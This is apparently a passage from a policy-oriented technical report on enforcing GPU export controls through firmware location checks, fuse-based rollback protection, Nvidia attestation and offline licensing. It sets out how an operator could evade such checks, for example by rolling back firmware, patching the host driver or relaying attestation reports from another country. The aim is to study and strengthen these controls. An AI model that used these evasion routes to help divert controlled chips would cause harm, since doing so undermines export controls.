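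On chips they have already sold, manufacturers can switch only some signature checks to quantum-resistant methods. On Hopper, for example, FSP checks an RSA signature on the first program that runs on the GSP. If FSP's updatable firmware does that check, Nvidia could probably change the method with an update. But FSP's boot ROM would still check the update itself with the method Nvidia built into it. If that method is vulnerable to quantum computers, an attacker with one could forge a signature on FSP firmware that leaves out the new check.

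New chips can require both an older signature and a post-quantum one, as Caliptra does. A chip that accepted either one alone would be only as secure as the weaker of the two. Requiring both also gives some protection if one of the new methods turns out to have a flaw. But it would not have prevented EntrySign if both signatures had covered the same weak hash.

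## Rollback to older firmware and the fuses that prevent it

An operator who finds a useful flaw in signed firmware can install the manufacturer's repaired version and still go back to the flawed one later. Rollback requires no forged signature or stolen key, because the manufacturer also signed the older version.

A firmware signature does not expire on its own, because it depends only on the image and the manufacturer's key, and neither changes with age. If Nvidia signed an image in 2023, the signature will still be valid in 2026 on any GPU that trusts the same key. Nvidia can take the image off its website, but operators still have copies. An expiry date in the image would help only if the chip had a clock that the operator could not reset.

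An older firmware version may predate the location check, or it may contain a bug that lets the operator take control of the firmware. To avoid the check, the operator has to run the old version whenever the chip is working. Exploiting a bug may take only one rollback, because the operator could copy a secret key and then return to the newest release before anyone inspects the chip.

### The minimum version

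The last test in the acceptance condition for secure boot, v ≥ v_min, defends against rollback. Here v is the image's security version number and v_min is the lowest one the chip accepts. CHIPS Alliance requires Caliptra to refuse firmware that fails this test, even if its signature is valid. The manufacturer's signature covers v, so the operator cannot give an old image a higher number.

The security version number is separate from the release number that customers see. A manufacturer can publish several releases with the same security version number and raise the number only when the manufacturer wants to be able to block earlier releases. A location check is therefore protected against rollback only if its release has a higher security version number than every release without the check.

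NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection* describes how this works on Jetson Orin, a family of small computers for robots and other devices. The comparison has three possible results:

- If the image's number is lower than the stored one, the device stops booting.
- If the numbers are equal, the device boots.
- If the image's number is higher, the device boots and burns fuses until the stored number matches.

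Nvidia calls this ratcheting. In an example from its documentation, the owner installs version 3 of a start-up program, replaces it with version 1 and restarts the device. The device reports a version mismatch and stops.

An operator fits the threat model of CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification*, which assumes an attacker who controls how firmware reaches the chip, whether through flash memory, a recovery interface or a network server.

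### How fuses store the minimum

Ordinary memory is a bad place to store the minimum firmware version because an operator could copy the memory's contents before an update and restore them afterwards, bringing back the old minimum. Petrie warns of this replay attack on records of used licenses, and adds that signing such a record would not prevent it because the old copy's signature would still be valid.

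Fuses prevent a replay because they change only from 0 to 1. This also means that they can't store the minimum as an ordinary binary number. In binary, 3 is 011 and 4 is 100, so going from 3 to 4 would require two fuses to change back to 0. Manufacturers count burned fuses instead:

v_min = b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ

Each b is 1 if that fuse has burned and 0 if it hasn't. Raising the minimum by one burns one more fuse, and no b can fall, so the total can't fall either. However, n fuses can count only to n, whereas n bits of ordinary memory could store numbers up to 2ⁿ − 1.

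| Firmware | Fuse bits | Highest possible minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra's own firmware | 128 | 128 |
| One other component on a Caliptra chip, with each bit stored three times | 32 | 10 |
| Boot configuration on Jetson Orin | 128 | 128 |

Caliptra's designers recommend storing each bit three times because a burned fuse can fail and read as 0, which would lower the minimum. The chip treats the bit as 1 if any of the three copies reads 1. This triples the number of fuses needed. If a manufacturer raised the minimum four times a year, 128 steps would last 32 years, and 10 steps would last two and a half.

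A chip that runs out of fuses still enforces the highest minimum firmware version they can record, but the manufacturer can no longer raise that minimum to block releases found to have flaws later. The main Caliptra specification requires room for at least 64 increases, which manufacturers are expected to use sparingly.

Chips also have too few fuses to give every program its own count. Jetson Orin's fuses protect one configuration file, which lists the minimum versions of the programs that start later. Caliptra lets several components share a count. If a component has no fuses assigned, Caliptra logs a warning and skips the individual version test, leaving only the minimum for the whole package. A manufacturer that put a location check in such a component would have to raise the package's minimum to prevent its rollback.

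On Caliptra chips, only code in ROM can burn these fuses, and it does so only when an authenticated image requires it. An attacker who takes over the firmware later therefore can't raise the minimum so high that the chip rejects every existing release. An operator also gains nothing by cutting the power during a burn, because an interrupted burn can't lower the count and the chip retries it at the next start.

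One fuse turns off Caliptra's rollback protection when burned, after which the chip accepts old firmware versions and stops raising the minimum version. An operator who found a way to burn it on a finished chip would remove the protection permanently, so CHIPS Alliance recommends that the ROM check the chip's lifecycle stage before allowing this.

### A worked example

Suppose a GPU's stored minimum security version number is 4, and the manufacturer then releases firmware with number 5, which adds a location check that no earlier firmware contains.

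| Image | Before the update (minimum 4) | After the update, fuse burned (minimum 5) | After the update, fuse not burned (minimum 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3, no check | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Version 4, no check | Boots | Rejected | Boots |
| Version 5, with check | Boots | Boots | Boots |

The first and last columns of results are the same because installing version 5 without burning the fuse does not prevent rollback. The GPU runs the check, but its operator can still go back to version 4.

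Now take 10,000 of these GPUs. Let a be the share that never update, and let b be the share of the updated chips whose fuse stays unburned. The number that can still run without the check is

U = 10,000 × [a + (1 − a) × b]

With a at 8 percent, 800 chips never update and 9,200 do. The result then depends on the fuses:

| Updated chips with the fuse unburned | Calculation | Chips able to run unchecked |
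|---|---|---|
| None | 800 + 0 | 800 |
| 10 percent | 800 + 920 | 1,720 |
| All | 800 + 9,200 | 10,000 |

The middle row could arise if the manufacturer raised the minimum only in a later release, and a tenth of the operators who had installed version 5 skipped that release. Even the best case leaves 800 GPUs, enough for 100 eight-GPU servers.

The manufacturer may also have to repeat the process. If someone finds a serious bug in version 5, the fix has to be released as version 6, and a chip whose minimum version is still 5 can still load the flawed release. The problem is much smaller for new chips, because the manufacturer can burn the fuses at the factory, as Petrie recommends.

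### Why manufacturers hesitate to raise the minimum

Updates sometimes fail, so many devices keep a second copy of their firmware to start from if the first does not work. Raising the minimum allowed version as soon as the new copy boots would make the old backup useless. Jetson Orin can keep two copies of its boot configuration, and it uses the lower of their version numbers to decide whether to burn fuses. On Nvidia network switches that have an external root-of-trust chip, new firmware replaces the backup only after it has booted successfully, according to NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements*. The copying can take a few minutes.

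If a manufacturer sets the minimum firmware version too high, it can't lower it again and has to publish a new release that meets the minimum. Thousands of expensive GPUs could depend on that release, so a cautious engineer might prefer to wait a few months before blowing the fuse.

Customers also have legitimate reasons to return to older firmware. HGX Hopper firmware 1.6.0, for example, fixed security flaws in the Video BIOS and the management controller. But NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* advises customers who use Protected PCIe, a mode for confidential computing, to install 1.7.0, because with 1.6.0 the GPU might lose its connection to the host during boot. A customer who had this problem before 1.7.0 came out would have wanted to reinstall the previous version, even though it still had the security flaws.

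CHIPS Alliance calls the ability to return to an earlier firmware version critical for the largest cloud companies. Intel warns owners of its network adapters that installing old firmware can undo security fixes, but also that enforcing a minimum version will limit their ability to roll back. An owner who mainly wants a working network may well choose to keep that ability.

Some designs therefore separate installing a release from raising the minimum. For components other than Caliptra's own firmware, a release can have security version number 10 but specify a minimum of 7. Customers can then return to versions 7 through 9 while they evaluate version 10, and a later release can raise the minimum to block the older versions. For Caliptra's own firmware, booting a release with a higher number raises the minimum automatically unless the manufacturer has disabled rollback protection.

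Jetson Orin leaves more of the decision to the customer, who must opt in by burning a separate fuse before the device will raise the minimum version it accepts for its boot configuration. This is reasonable when the owner wants protection from outsiders. It would be useless for a location check, because the operator who might roll back the firmware would also decide whether to prevent rollback.

For Nvidia's own software, the company's automotive chips add together two fuse counts, one that Nvidia sets on its production line and one that can increase after the chip is sold. Software cannot change the factory count, so it is hard for an operator to interfere with. Nvidia decides whether to raise that count based on how critical a flaw is, but raising it protects only chips that Nvidia has yet to make.

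### How old firmware undermined AMD's attestation

The clearest published case of rollback defeating a remote check involves Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), a feature of AMD's server CPUs. SEV encrypts the memory of a customer's virtual machine so that the cloud company running the server cannot read it. Before sending any secrets, the customer asks for proof that SEV is on. A small security processor inside the CPU provides the proof using a private key specific to that CPU, and AMD certifies the matching public key.

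Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, studied the first generation of AMD's Epyc server CPUs, called Naples. They found a flaw in the security processor's operating system that let them load altered firmware despite the signature check. AMD had fixed the flaw in newer versions, but the processor had no rollback protection, so the researchers could reinstall a vulnerable version on a fully updated machine.

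The researchers then loaded their own version of the SEV firmware, which could read and write the security processor's memory, and used it to extract the private keys of three CPUs. They proved that the keys were real by creating signatures that passed verification with AMD's certificates.

The keys were useful beyond the machines they came from. A dishonest cloud company could use one to pretend that a server had SEV when it did not. Buhren and colleagues also described an attack on servers with no firmware flaw. Cloud companies routinely move virtual machines between servers, and SEV checks the destination's certificates and then encrypts the memory for the transfer. An attacker with a key from any SEV-capable CPU could pose as the destination and decrypt the memory.

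An extracted GPU key would cause a similar problem for a location check, because another device could then answer in the GPU's place. Checking the GPU's current firmware version would not reveal that its operator had rolled it back earlier. Extracting the key would be harder on an H100 than it was on Naples, because only the SEC2 processor can read the H100's identity key. An operator would need an old, exploitable version of SEC2's firmware that the GPU still accepted.

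AMD could not add a version test to Naples CPUs it had already sold, because the code that checks the security processor's operating system is in ROM. AMD told the researchers that it could instead change a fuse setting so that the CPU would trust a different signing key. Intel uses the same idea on its Stratix 10 chips, where burning a fuse cancels a key and invalidates everything signed with it, including old firmware (Intel, *AN 933*, 2020).

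Revoking a key is cruder than raising the minimum firmware version, because the manufacturer has to sign every release it still wants to support with a new key. Chips also have few spare keys. Caliptra, for example, has room for four of the manufacturer's ECDSA keys, which allows three changes. Buhren and colleagues examined ten firmware images from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had revoked a key. The latest images still used the same key as the vulnerable version.

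Revocation would also have come too late for any key that an attacker had already extracted. On Naples, the CPU calculates its private key from a secret in its fuses, S, using a one-way function called KDF:

Key = KDF(S)

The firmware version plays no part, so the key stays the same for the life of the CPU. Buhren and colleagues proposed including the versions of the security processor's operating system, PV, and of the SEV firmware, SV:

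S₁ = KDF(PV, S)

S₂ = KDF(SV, S₁)

Key = KDF(S₂)

Under this design, every combination of versions would produce a different key, and AMD would certify each one separately. The ROM would calculate S₁ and then block access to S, so old firmware could not compute the key of a newer release. Customers would accept only certificates for current versions, so they would reject a key stolen through a bug in an old one.

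A GPU manufacturer could use the same design for a location check. A chip rolled back to firmware without the check would lose access to the key that the verifier expects, so it could not produce valid evidence of its location, but it would still compute at full speed. A minimum firmware version set in fuses would also force the chip to run the check, but only after someone has raised the minimum to exclude the older firmware.

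### What Nvidia documents for its data center GPUs

Nvidia's product brief for the H100 NVL lists rollback protection and key revocation, from which Petrie infers that the H100 has secure memory for storing a minimum firmware version. The inference is reasonable, but the brief does not specify how many times Nvidia can raise the minimum or whether it has ever done so. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits.

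The brief places rollback protection in the external root-of-trust chip, which checks the firmware stored on the board. The GSP's main firmware comes from the server's disk instead, so a location check in that firmware would need the GPU itself to enforce a minimum version. Nvidia's GPUs have had some means of revoking firmware since the Turing generation, but it is unclear whether this covers the GSP's main firmware.

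More recent evidence comes from Nvidia's compatibility page for Secure AI, its name for confidential computing on its GPUs. There, Nvidia tells customers who use Secure AI with HGX Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later that rollback to 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported". Hopper versions up to 1.7.1 contained the Video BIOS flaw, since fixed, that let a local user set an unsafe level of debug access. Nvidia may have wanted to keep customers from bringing the flaw back, but the page gives no reason.

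"Not supported" also doesn't necessarily mean "impossible". Burned fuses might make the hardware reject 1.7.1, or Nvidia might simply decline to help customers who install it. NVIDIA's *Networking ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes* also describe downgrading network cards below version 40.45.1020 as "not supported". For other products, downgrading is an ordinary part of maintenance. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* has a chapter on forcing a firmware downgrade, although these servers contain many components besides GPUs, and each could have its own rules.

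Nvidia's Hopper GPUs probably have the hardware to block old firmware, but Nvidia's public documents do not show which old releases a given H100 would refuse. A regulator would need a list of those releases from Nvidia, along with signed evidence of the minimum firmware version stored on each chip.

### Chips that never receive the update

A fuse can stop an operator from going back to version 4 only if the operator has booted version 5, since the fuse isn't burned until then. An operator who never boots version 5 can keep running version 4 for the life of the chip. On Caliptra chips, the stored minimum version carries over to a new owner, so a GPU diverted after the update still can't run version 4, while a GPU diverted before the update can keep running version 4 without the check.

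Petrie suggests several ways to get owners to update chips they already have. Governments could require updates by law or make them a condition of favorable treatment in later export license decisions, and manufacturers could make them a condition of the warranty. These measures would work on a cloud company that expects to buy more GPUs next year. They are less likely to work on a smuggler who bought through a shell company, because the smuggler has no license record to protect and is unlikely to send a faulty GPU back to Nvidia.

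Chips that never update are therefore more likely than others to have been diverted. Suppose smugglers had diverted 300 of the 10,000 GPUs before version 5 came out, and none of those received it. They would be 3 percent of all the chips but 37.5 percent of the 800 that did not update. If the manufacturer knew which chips had proved that their minimum was 5, inspectors could start with the owners of the other 800, so the update would help find diverted chips even though it could not control them.

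Expiring permission, under which a chip stops working unless it regularly receives a new license, would not affect these chips either. The code that checks for a license is part of the firmware, and version 4 doesn't contain it. Expiring permission could help only if the chip already had that code when it was diverted. The chip would then stop when its last license ran out, and the manufacturer could refuse a new one until the operator had installed the latest release and raised the minimum version. The GPUs that smugglers brought into China in 2024 left the factory without this requirement and can keep running their original firmware until they wear out.

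## Measured boot and device attestation on Hopper and Blackwell

A manufacturer can release firmware that contains a location check, but secure boot gives the manufacturer no remote evidence of which chips are running that firmware. Measured boot can provide this evidence because the chip can report the hashes of the firmware it loaded.

Secure boot restricts which firmware a chip can run, and measured boot records a hash of the firmware it loads. A chip with only measured boot would run altered firmware and record an unfamiliar hash. Nvidia's Hopper GPUs use both, so secure boot should stop altered firmware before it can appear in an attestation report. The report is mostly useful for showing which of Nvidia's many signed releases a GPU has loaded, since secure boot accepts any of them that meets the minimum version.

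The record would be worthless if firmware could write its own entry, because altered firmware would enter the hash of the genuine version. Hopper makes this harder by tying a signing key to the firmware. As Gu and colleagues describe it, the GPU combines a secret in its fuses with measurements of certain firmware to produce the attestation key, AK, which signs the report:

AK = KDF(S, m)

Here S is the secret, m is the set of measurements, and KDF is a one-way function. Different firmware gives a different m and therefore a different key. Buhren and colleagues proposed a similar design for AMD's CPUs, in which AMD would certify the key for each firmware version. A Hopper GPU instead certifies its own attestation key, using a permanent Device Identity Key from the factory. The key for an older release would presumably get a valid certificate too, so the verifier still has to check the firmware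 version.

### The exchange between verifier and GPU

Software requests a GPU's certificates and measurements through SPDM, the industry standard for such requests. NVIDIA (2025) lists the SPDM requests that its network devices support. The requester and the device first agree on the protocol version and cryptographic methods, and then the requester asks for certificates and measurements. On an H100, a program on the GSP answers the requests and Nvidia's kernel driver sends them, so every message passes through software that the operator controls.

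Gu and colleagues traced the process on an H100. With a remote verifier, it works roughly like this:

1. The verifier chooses a new random number, 32 bytes long, and sends it to the host.
2. The host returns a chain of five certificates. Two come from the GPU: one for the attestation key and one for the Device Identity Key. The driver supplies the other three, which lead up to Nvidia's root certificate.
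3. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, checks each signature in the chain, and asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
4. The driver passes the random number to the GPU with a request for measurements.
5. The GPU returns a report that contains the random number and the measurements, signed with the attestation key.
6. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, then reads the driver and Video BIOS versions from the report.
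7. The verifier downloads Nvidia's Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs) for those two versions, checks Nvidia's signatures on them, and compares their values with the measurements.

Without the root certificate replacement in step 3, the operator could modify the driver to supply their own root and a matching chain of false certificates.

The random number prevents the operator from saving a good report and resending it later, but only if the verifier chooses the number. In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study of H100s on Google Cloud by the security company CENSUS, the server chose the number for its own GPU. That was reasonable because the client had already attested the server's software through the server's Intel CPU. A smuggler's server would not have been attested this way, and could reuse an old number along with the old report.

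The report has room for 64 measurements, and each manifest lists acceptable values for some of them. If mᵢ is the measurement at position i and Gᵢ is the set of values that the manifests allow there, the comparison succeeds only if

mᵢ ∈ Gᵢ for every position i that the manifests cover

The driver and Video BIOS manifests must not both cover the same position. If they do, Nvidia's software reports a conflict.

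A verifier can do the comparison itself or send the evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which returns a signed token with the results. Nvidia's *GPU Evidence Verification* warns that anyone with elevated privileges on the host can compromise verification that runs there. Every operator has those privileges, so the verifier should check the evidence on a machine outside the operator's control.

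### What the claims mean

The token consists of claims, which are individual findings about the GPU and its evidence. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* defines about thirty of them in its latest version. These matter most for a location check:

| Claim | Good result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Enabled | Whether the signed firmware contains a location check |
| Debug state | Disabled | Whether the firmware has an exploitable bug |
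| Driver and Video BIOS version match | Each manifest is for the version the GPU reported | Whether that version is recent |
| Random number match | The GPU made the report for this request | Where the GPU was |
| Firmware identifier match | The attestation certificate belongs to the firmware in the report | Whether Nvidia still recommends that firmware |
| Measurement result | The measurements match the manifests | What the measured code does |

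The secure boot claim covers the GPU, not the server's motherboard.

A verifier should reject a GPU with debugging enabled, even if its measurements are good, because someone could have changed the firmware after the chip measured it. It is unclear whether the debug-status claim would have revealed the unsafe debug setting that a flaw in Hopper's Video BIOS allowed in versions up to 1.7.1.

The version match confirms that the verifier compared the GPU with the right manifest, but it does not show that the operator has installed the latest release. A GPU with a two-year-old driver package can match a two-year-old manifest. To check the software's age, a verifier has to read the version numbers, which are also included in the claims.

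Measurements are also limited by when the chip takes them. NVIDIA measures some "runtime" states, so the attestation report covers more than start-up. But an operator who used a bug to take control of firmware while it was running would not necessarily change any measured value. In that case, the report would correctly describe the firmware that the GPU had loaded, but the GPU would be running something else.

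### What the "driver" measurements cover

Nvidia's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly", according to a reply in the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, even though Nvidia calls one of the two manifests the driver manifest. The reply explained that the GPU measures its Video BIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it. A developer in the thread had assumed that the manifest covered the driver on the host. The developer had loaded a kernel module modified for another project and was surprised when the GPU still passed the manifest check.

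Nvidia's documentation is consistent with this. Its list of measured components includes "Driver UCodes", defined as microcode that the GPU loads and runs. The list also covers hardware settings, the Video BIOS and the state of the hardware during start-up, but no software that runs on the host's CPU. CENSUS reached the same conclusion, but its wording is so close to the forum reply that it may have drawn on the thread. The developer's experiment is the best evidence because it tested the question directly.

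The name probably comes from how Nvidia distributes this firmware. A driver release includes firmware for the GSP, and Nvidia publishes a manifest for each release. According to the IETF, which develops internet standards, anyone can list the manifests, whose names combine a chip with a driver version such as 535.104.05.

A changed host kernel module would therefore not appear in the measurements, and a verifier would need evidence from the CPU to detect it. In confidential computing, the CPU measures the protected virtual machine that contains the driver and can sign its own report. CENSUS tested this by building an Ubuntu image, calculating some of its expected measurements and starting it on Google Cloud. At least one of the CPU's measurement registers matched the prediction.

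A regulator could in principle require operators to run their GPUs inside an approved virtual machine with an approved driver, and to prove it with both reports. This would close the gap that the forum developer found. But the check would then also depend on the CPU's security, and researchers have repeatedly broken AMD's and Intel's protections for virtual machines. Every customer would also have to use a regulator-approved image, which might be hard to reconcile with the variety of software that data centers run.

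The GPU's fuses are a more useful part of the measurements. Nvidia repairs some Hopper GPUs by using fuses to permanently disable faulty memory channels, and warns that this changes their measurements. Drivers older than 550.127.05 came with manifests that did not account for the repair, so honest customers' GPUs could fail attestation.

The episode confirms that at least some fuses affect the report. If the fuses that store the minimum firmware version also affect it, the report might already contain the evidence a regulator needs to rule out rollback. Nvidia has not said which measurement, if any, includes those fuses.

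### Three cases

Suppose Nvidia has put a location check in the GSP's firmware, and a verifier requests an attestation report from an H100. The operator might have patched the host driver, gone back to older firmware or blocked the request:

| What the verifier sees | Approved firmware, patched host driver | Older firmware, valid manifest | Older firmware, revoked manifest | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
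| Signature and random number | Correct | Correct | Correct | Nothing to check |
| Measurements | Match | Match | No valid manifest to compare | Nothing to check |
| Version | Current | Older | Older | None |
| Overall result | Pass | Pass, unless the verifier requires a newer version | Fail | Error or silence |

**Approved firmware with a patched host driver.** The attestation report is genuine and all its claims are valid, because the GPU is running the firmware that Nvidia approved. The patched driver cannot change the signed report, but it can falsify unsigned readings or discard location challenges. One of Nvidia's tools compares the driver version in the report with the version the driver provides, but a patched driver can pass this check by keeping the original version number.

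The pass is accurate if the location check is entirely in the firmware, which the patch has not changed, but misleading if the check is in the host driver. A verifier who assumed that "driver measurements" covered the host driver could receive a passing report every day from servers whose operator had removed the check.

If the GPU accepts an older signed firmware release, it measures that release correctly and reports its true version. The operator cannot pass it off as the newest release, because the signed report includes the version and the newer manifest would contain different hashes. But the verifier normally fetches the manifest for whatever version the GPU reports, so the old firmware passes as long as that manifest is valid.

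Nvidia can change this by revoking the certificate behind an old manifest. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users with a revoked driver or Video BIOS manifest to switch to another version. Nvidia can also put a certificate on hold, which produces a warning. Users of its local verifier can choose to continue despite the hold, so two verifiers could give different results for the same GPU.

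A verifier can reject old firmware without waiting for Nvidia to revoke it. Nvidia lets users of its newer attestation tool apply their own policy to the results, so a regulator could require a firmware version that includes the location check. Attestation would then reveal a rollback that the fuses had failed to prevent, although the GPU would keep computing. Detecting such rollbacks is probably the most valuable thing that attestation adds to a location check, and it requires no new hardware.

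If an operator blocks the attestation request or unplugs the network cable, the verifier receives no signature, version or measurements, and at most gets an error. According to NVIDIA's guide to common failures, a request can also fail because of a network fault, or a software flaw or disruption on the local machine. Because a missing reply can have an innocent cause, the verifier can only set a deadline and investigate if no reply arrives by then.

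In Hopper's confidential computing mode, the GPU doesn't accept work until the user or the software that manages the server sets it to a "ready" state. NVIDIA says that the GPU doesn't enter this state automatically after passing attestation, and CENSUS found that the attestation report doesn't record the state. The ready state protects a careful customer from sending data to an unchecked GPU, but an operator who wants to skip attestation can set it anyway. Outside confidential computing mode, the GPU doesn't need to be set to ready.

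### Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin

Nvidia experimented with SPDM on the Ampere generation, but a reply in the forum thread *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?* called this a proof of concept. Hopper was the first generation on which customers could use attestation in practice, with confidential computing. Nvidia's list of supported Hopper chips includes the H800 and H20, which the company designed for the Chinese market.

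According to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, attesting one Blackwell GPU takes the same steps as attesting one Hopper GPU and produces claims in the same format. A verifier built for the H100 should therefore need few changes for the B200.

The generations differ more in Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring service that Nvidia now requires neoclouds outside the United States to use. Its integrity check is available on Blackwell and Vera Rubin but not on Hopper. The check runs once a day by default, or whenever the customer asks. The agent on the host collects signed evidence from the GPU and sends it to NRAS, which compares it with the manifests and returns a pass or fail to Fleet Intelligence. The customer sees the result on the dashboard.

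Nvidia has not explained why Fleet Intelligence's attestation leaves out Hopper. The most likely reason is that it attests GPUs in ordinary mode, which most data center GPUs run in, while Hopper's attestation was built for confidential computing mode. Nvidia's newer software has a separate way to collect evidence from GPUs in ordinary mode, and Hopper may lack the firmware or hardware it needs. Nvidia could still add the feature if only firmware is missing, but if Hopper lacks the hardware, the H100s already in use will never have it.

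The check may also cover less than attestation does in confidential computing mode. NVIDIA says its Video BIOS builds produce the manifests behind Fleet Intelligence, and does not mention driver builds. That could be loose wording, but if the check leaves out the firmware that the driver loads, it does not cover the GSP's main program, the most natural place for a location check.

A daily report also describes the GPU at only one moment. An operator who knew when the check would run could load approved firmware for it and run other firmware for the rest of the day. If each restart took ten minutes, two restarts would take up 20 minutes a day, or about 1.4 percent of the GPU's working time. A verifier can prevent this by requesting reports at unpredictable times and setting a response deadline shorter than a restart. Fleet Intelligence lets the customer set the schedule, which is sensible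 for maintenance but unsuitable for catching smugglers.

Later systems may make attestation a routine part of starting a server by using Trusted I/O. Gu and colleagues describe this technology, in which the CPU checks a GPU's identity and measurements before letting it access a virtual machine's private memory. Linux gained initial support in February 2026, but Hopper and Blackwell did not yet use Trusted I/O with Nvidia's 590 driver series. Trusted I/O is meant to protect a customer from a bad GPU or a dishonest cloud company, so an operator who owned the whole system could still choose not to use it.

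### What outsiders can check

A matching hash proves that the GPU loaded the firmware Nvidia listed. To learn what that firmware does, an outsider would need its source code and a way to rebuild it into a file with the same hash. Nvidia keeps most of the firmware closed-source. When the forum developer asked how to reproduce the driver measurements without querying a GPU, the reply did not include a method.

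Nvidia doesn't disclose what most of the individual measurements mean. The manifests give them generic names such as "Measurement_1" and don't link them to particular programs or settings. If measurement 23 failed, an inspector could not look up whether the operator had altered the GSP's firmware or changed something harmless. By contrast, Nvidia's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains each measurement of its ConnectX-8 network card.

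Gu and colleagues met the same secrecy about other parts of the GPU and called on Nvidia to explain the registers that stay visible to the host. They tested only H100s used one at a time.

CENSUS used public source code to rebuild the Intel program that signs CPU attestation reports, and got the same hash as Intel's official version. It could not do this for the module that manages Intel's protected virtual machines, or fully inspect the start-up firmware that Google supplies for those machines. The successful rebuild is a useful model for GPUs. If Nvidia published the source code of a small location check in a form that others could rebuild, a regulator could confirm that the approved hash belonged to that code.

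The verifier also depends on Nvidia at nearly every step. Nvidia certifies the GPUs, writes the manifests, decides which certificates to revoke and, through NRAS, often evaluates the evidence. Local verification avoids NRAS but still uses Nvidia's manifest and revocation services, according to the company's *Attestation using Local Verifier*. Intel runs an attestation service that supports the H100 and B200, but its combined CPU and GPU check did not work when CENSUS tried it on Google Cloud.

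CENSUS warned of a related danger in Intel's system. Intel can derive the private key that certifies each CPU's attestation key, so it could sign a false report that outsiders would accept, though CENSUS considered this unlikely. Nvidia has comparable power because it issues its GPUs' certificates. But a regulator already has to trust Nvidia to design the chip honestly, so this power adds less risk than it may seem to. Ordinary mistakes are the more practical worry. CENSUS found a bug in Intel's attestation service during its tests, and it recommends checking the service's answer against the original evidence.

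Gu and colleagues excluded sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe its connections. An operator who extracted a GPU's keys this way could forge reports with valid signatures, and the verifier could not detect the forgery from the reports alone.

### Why attested firmware can be anywhere

None of Nvidia's attestation claims gives a location. The closest is an optional list of the GPU's connections to NVSwitches, the chips that link GPUs within a server or rack. This list could help show that a group of GPUs is still together, but not which country it is in. If a company moved an H100 from Tokyo to Shanghai without changing its firmware or settings, every measurement would still match.

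Nvidia's attestation services collect the IP addresses of the computers that contact them, but the computer that sends the evidence need not be the one that contains the GPU. Nvidia's attestation tool can save evidence to a file for another machine to verify. An operator in Shanghai could have the GPU sign a fresh request and submit the report from Singapore, and the signature and random number would both be correct.

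Timing the attestation request would be a poor way to check a GPU's location. If the GPU took 100 milliseconds to gather and sign its measurements, the delay would add 10,000 kilometers to the calculated distance. A location check requires a much quicker reply, in which the GPU signs little more than the random number the landmark sent.

Attestation can make such a reply more trustworthy. If the firmware signed landmarks' challenges with a key authenticated by the attestation report, the verifier would know the reply came from a genuine GPU running code that does not falsify its replies. Nvidia's published claims do not include such a key, so the company would have to add one or let the firmware use the existing attestation key for the timed exchange.

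## Making a chip's operation depend on the check

Attestation can show a verifier that a GPU has been rolled back to older firmware, and a missed deadline can show that it has stopped responding, but the GPU keeps computing in both cases. A smuggler who disconnects a rack of GPUs from the internet loses nothing unless someone comes looking for the rack or the chips can't run without something the smuggler can no longer get.

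A manufacturer or government can respond to a failed check by investigating, ending support or refusing to sell more chips. Alternatively, a limit built into the chip can slow or stop it until it receives new permission.

### Consequences outside the chip

External consequences need no new engineering, and companies already use them. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, relays a CNBC report that sellers of Nvidia chips have told neoclouds they won't supply GPUs if any of the capacity goes to Chinese firms. Nvidia is making Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States, and Martin reports that the company is also creating a team for national security and global intelligence.

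Whether such measures deter an operator depends on what the operator has to lose. If G is the gain from diverting a group of chips, p the chance that someone notices and acts, and L the resulting loss, diversion is a bad bet only when

p × L > G

A location check that reports to a verifier raises p but does not change L, which is close to zero for a shell company set up to place one order. Ending support adds little to L, because anyone can download Nvidia's drivers.

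External consequences also take time. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records senators questioning him on December 3, 2026, about chips smuggled into China and about sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. A hearing can change who gets future shipments, but it does not stop a GPU that is already running in China.

### Offline licensing

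The quickest way to put a limit inside the chip is to add it to the firmware. In offline licensing, a 2024 design by Petrie, a chip does not compute unless it has an unused license from a regulator. A license is a small file, signed with the regulator's private key, that contains an allowance of clock cycles, the identifier of one chip and a license number. The firmware contains the matching public key, so an operator can't substitute another key without invalidating the manufacturer's signature on the firmware.

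After secure boot, the chip does the following:

1. It looks for a stored license and checks the signature, the chip identifier and the allowance. The license number must be higher than any the chip has used before.
2. If the license passes, the chip permanently records the number as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
3. The meter counts down as the chip runs.
4. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another license. If it finds none, it reports an error and computes nothing.

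The regulator would use the location check to decide whether to issue a chip's next license, and a chip that failed the check or stopped responding would not get one. The license itself doesn't contain a location.

Counting cycles also avoids the problem of keeping time securely, because the chip never needs to know the date. Restarting the server doesn't reset anything in the operator's favor, since the chip loses whatever remains of its current license when the power goes off. Petrie's example license allows 10¹⁵ cycles. On a chip running at 2 GHz, that lasts

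10¹⁵ ÷ (2 × 10⁹ per second) = 500,000 seconds, or about 5.8 days

License size is hard to choose because the safest way to record used licenses is to burn fuses, and a chip has few to spare. With 100 spare fuses and one burned per license, a chip would run out after about 19 months with licenses of this size. Licenses ten times larger would extend that to almost 16 years, but a diverted chip could then run for up to 58 days on its last one. Every power cut would also burn a fuse, and an honest customer would lose the rest of a license.

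Petrie's alternative needs no record. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing random data, and the regulator signs it. The owner therefore has to contact the regulator whenever a server restarts, though a message carried by hand would be enough.

Petrie ranks the hardware features that the design needs:

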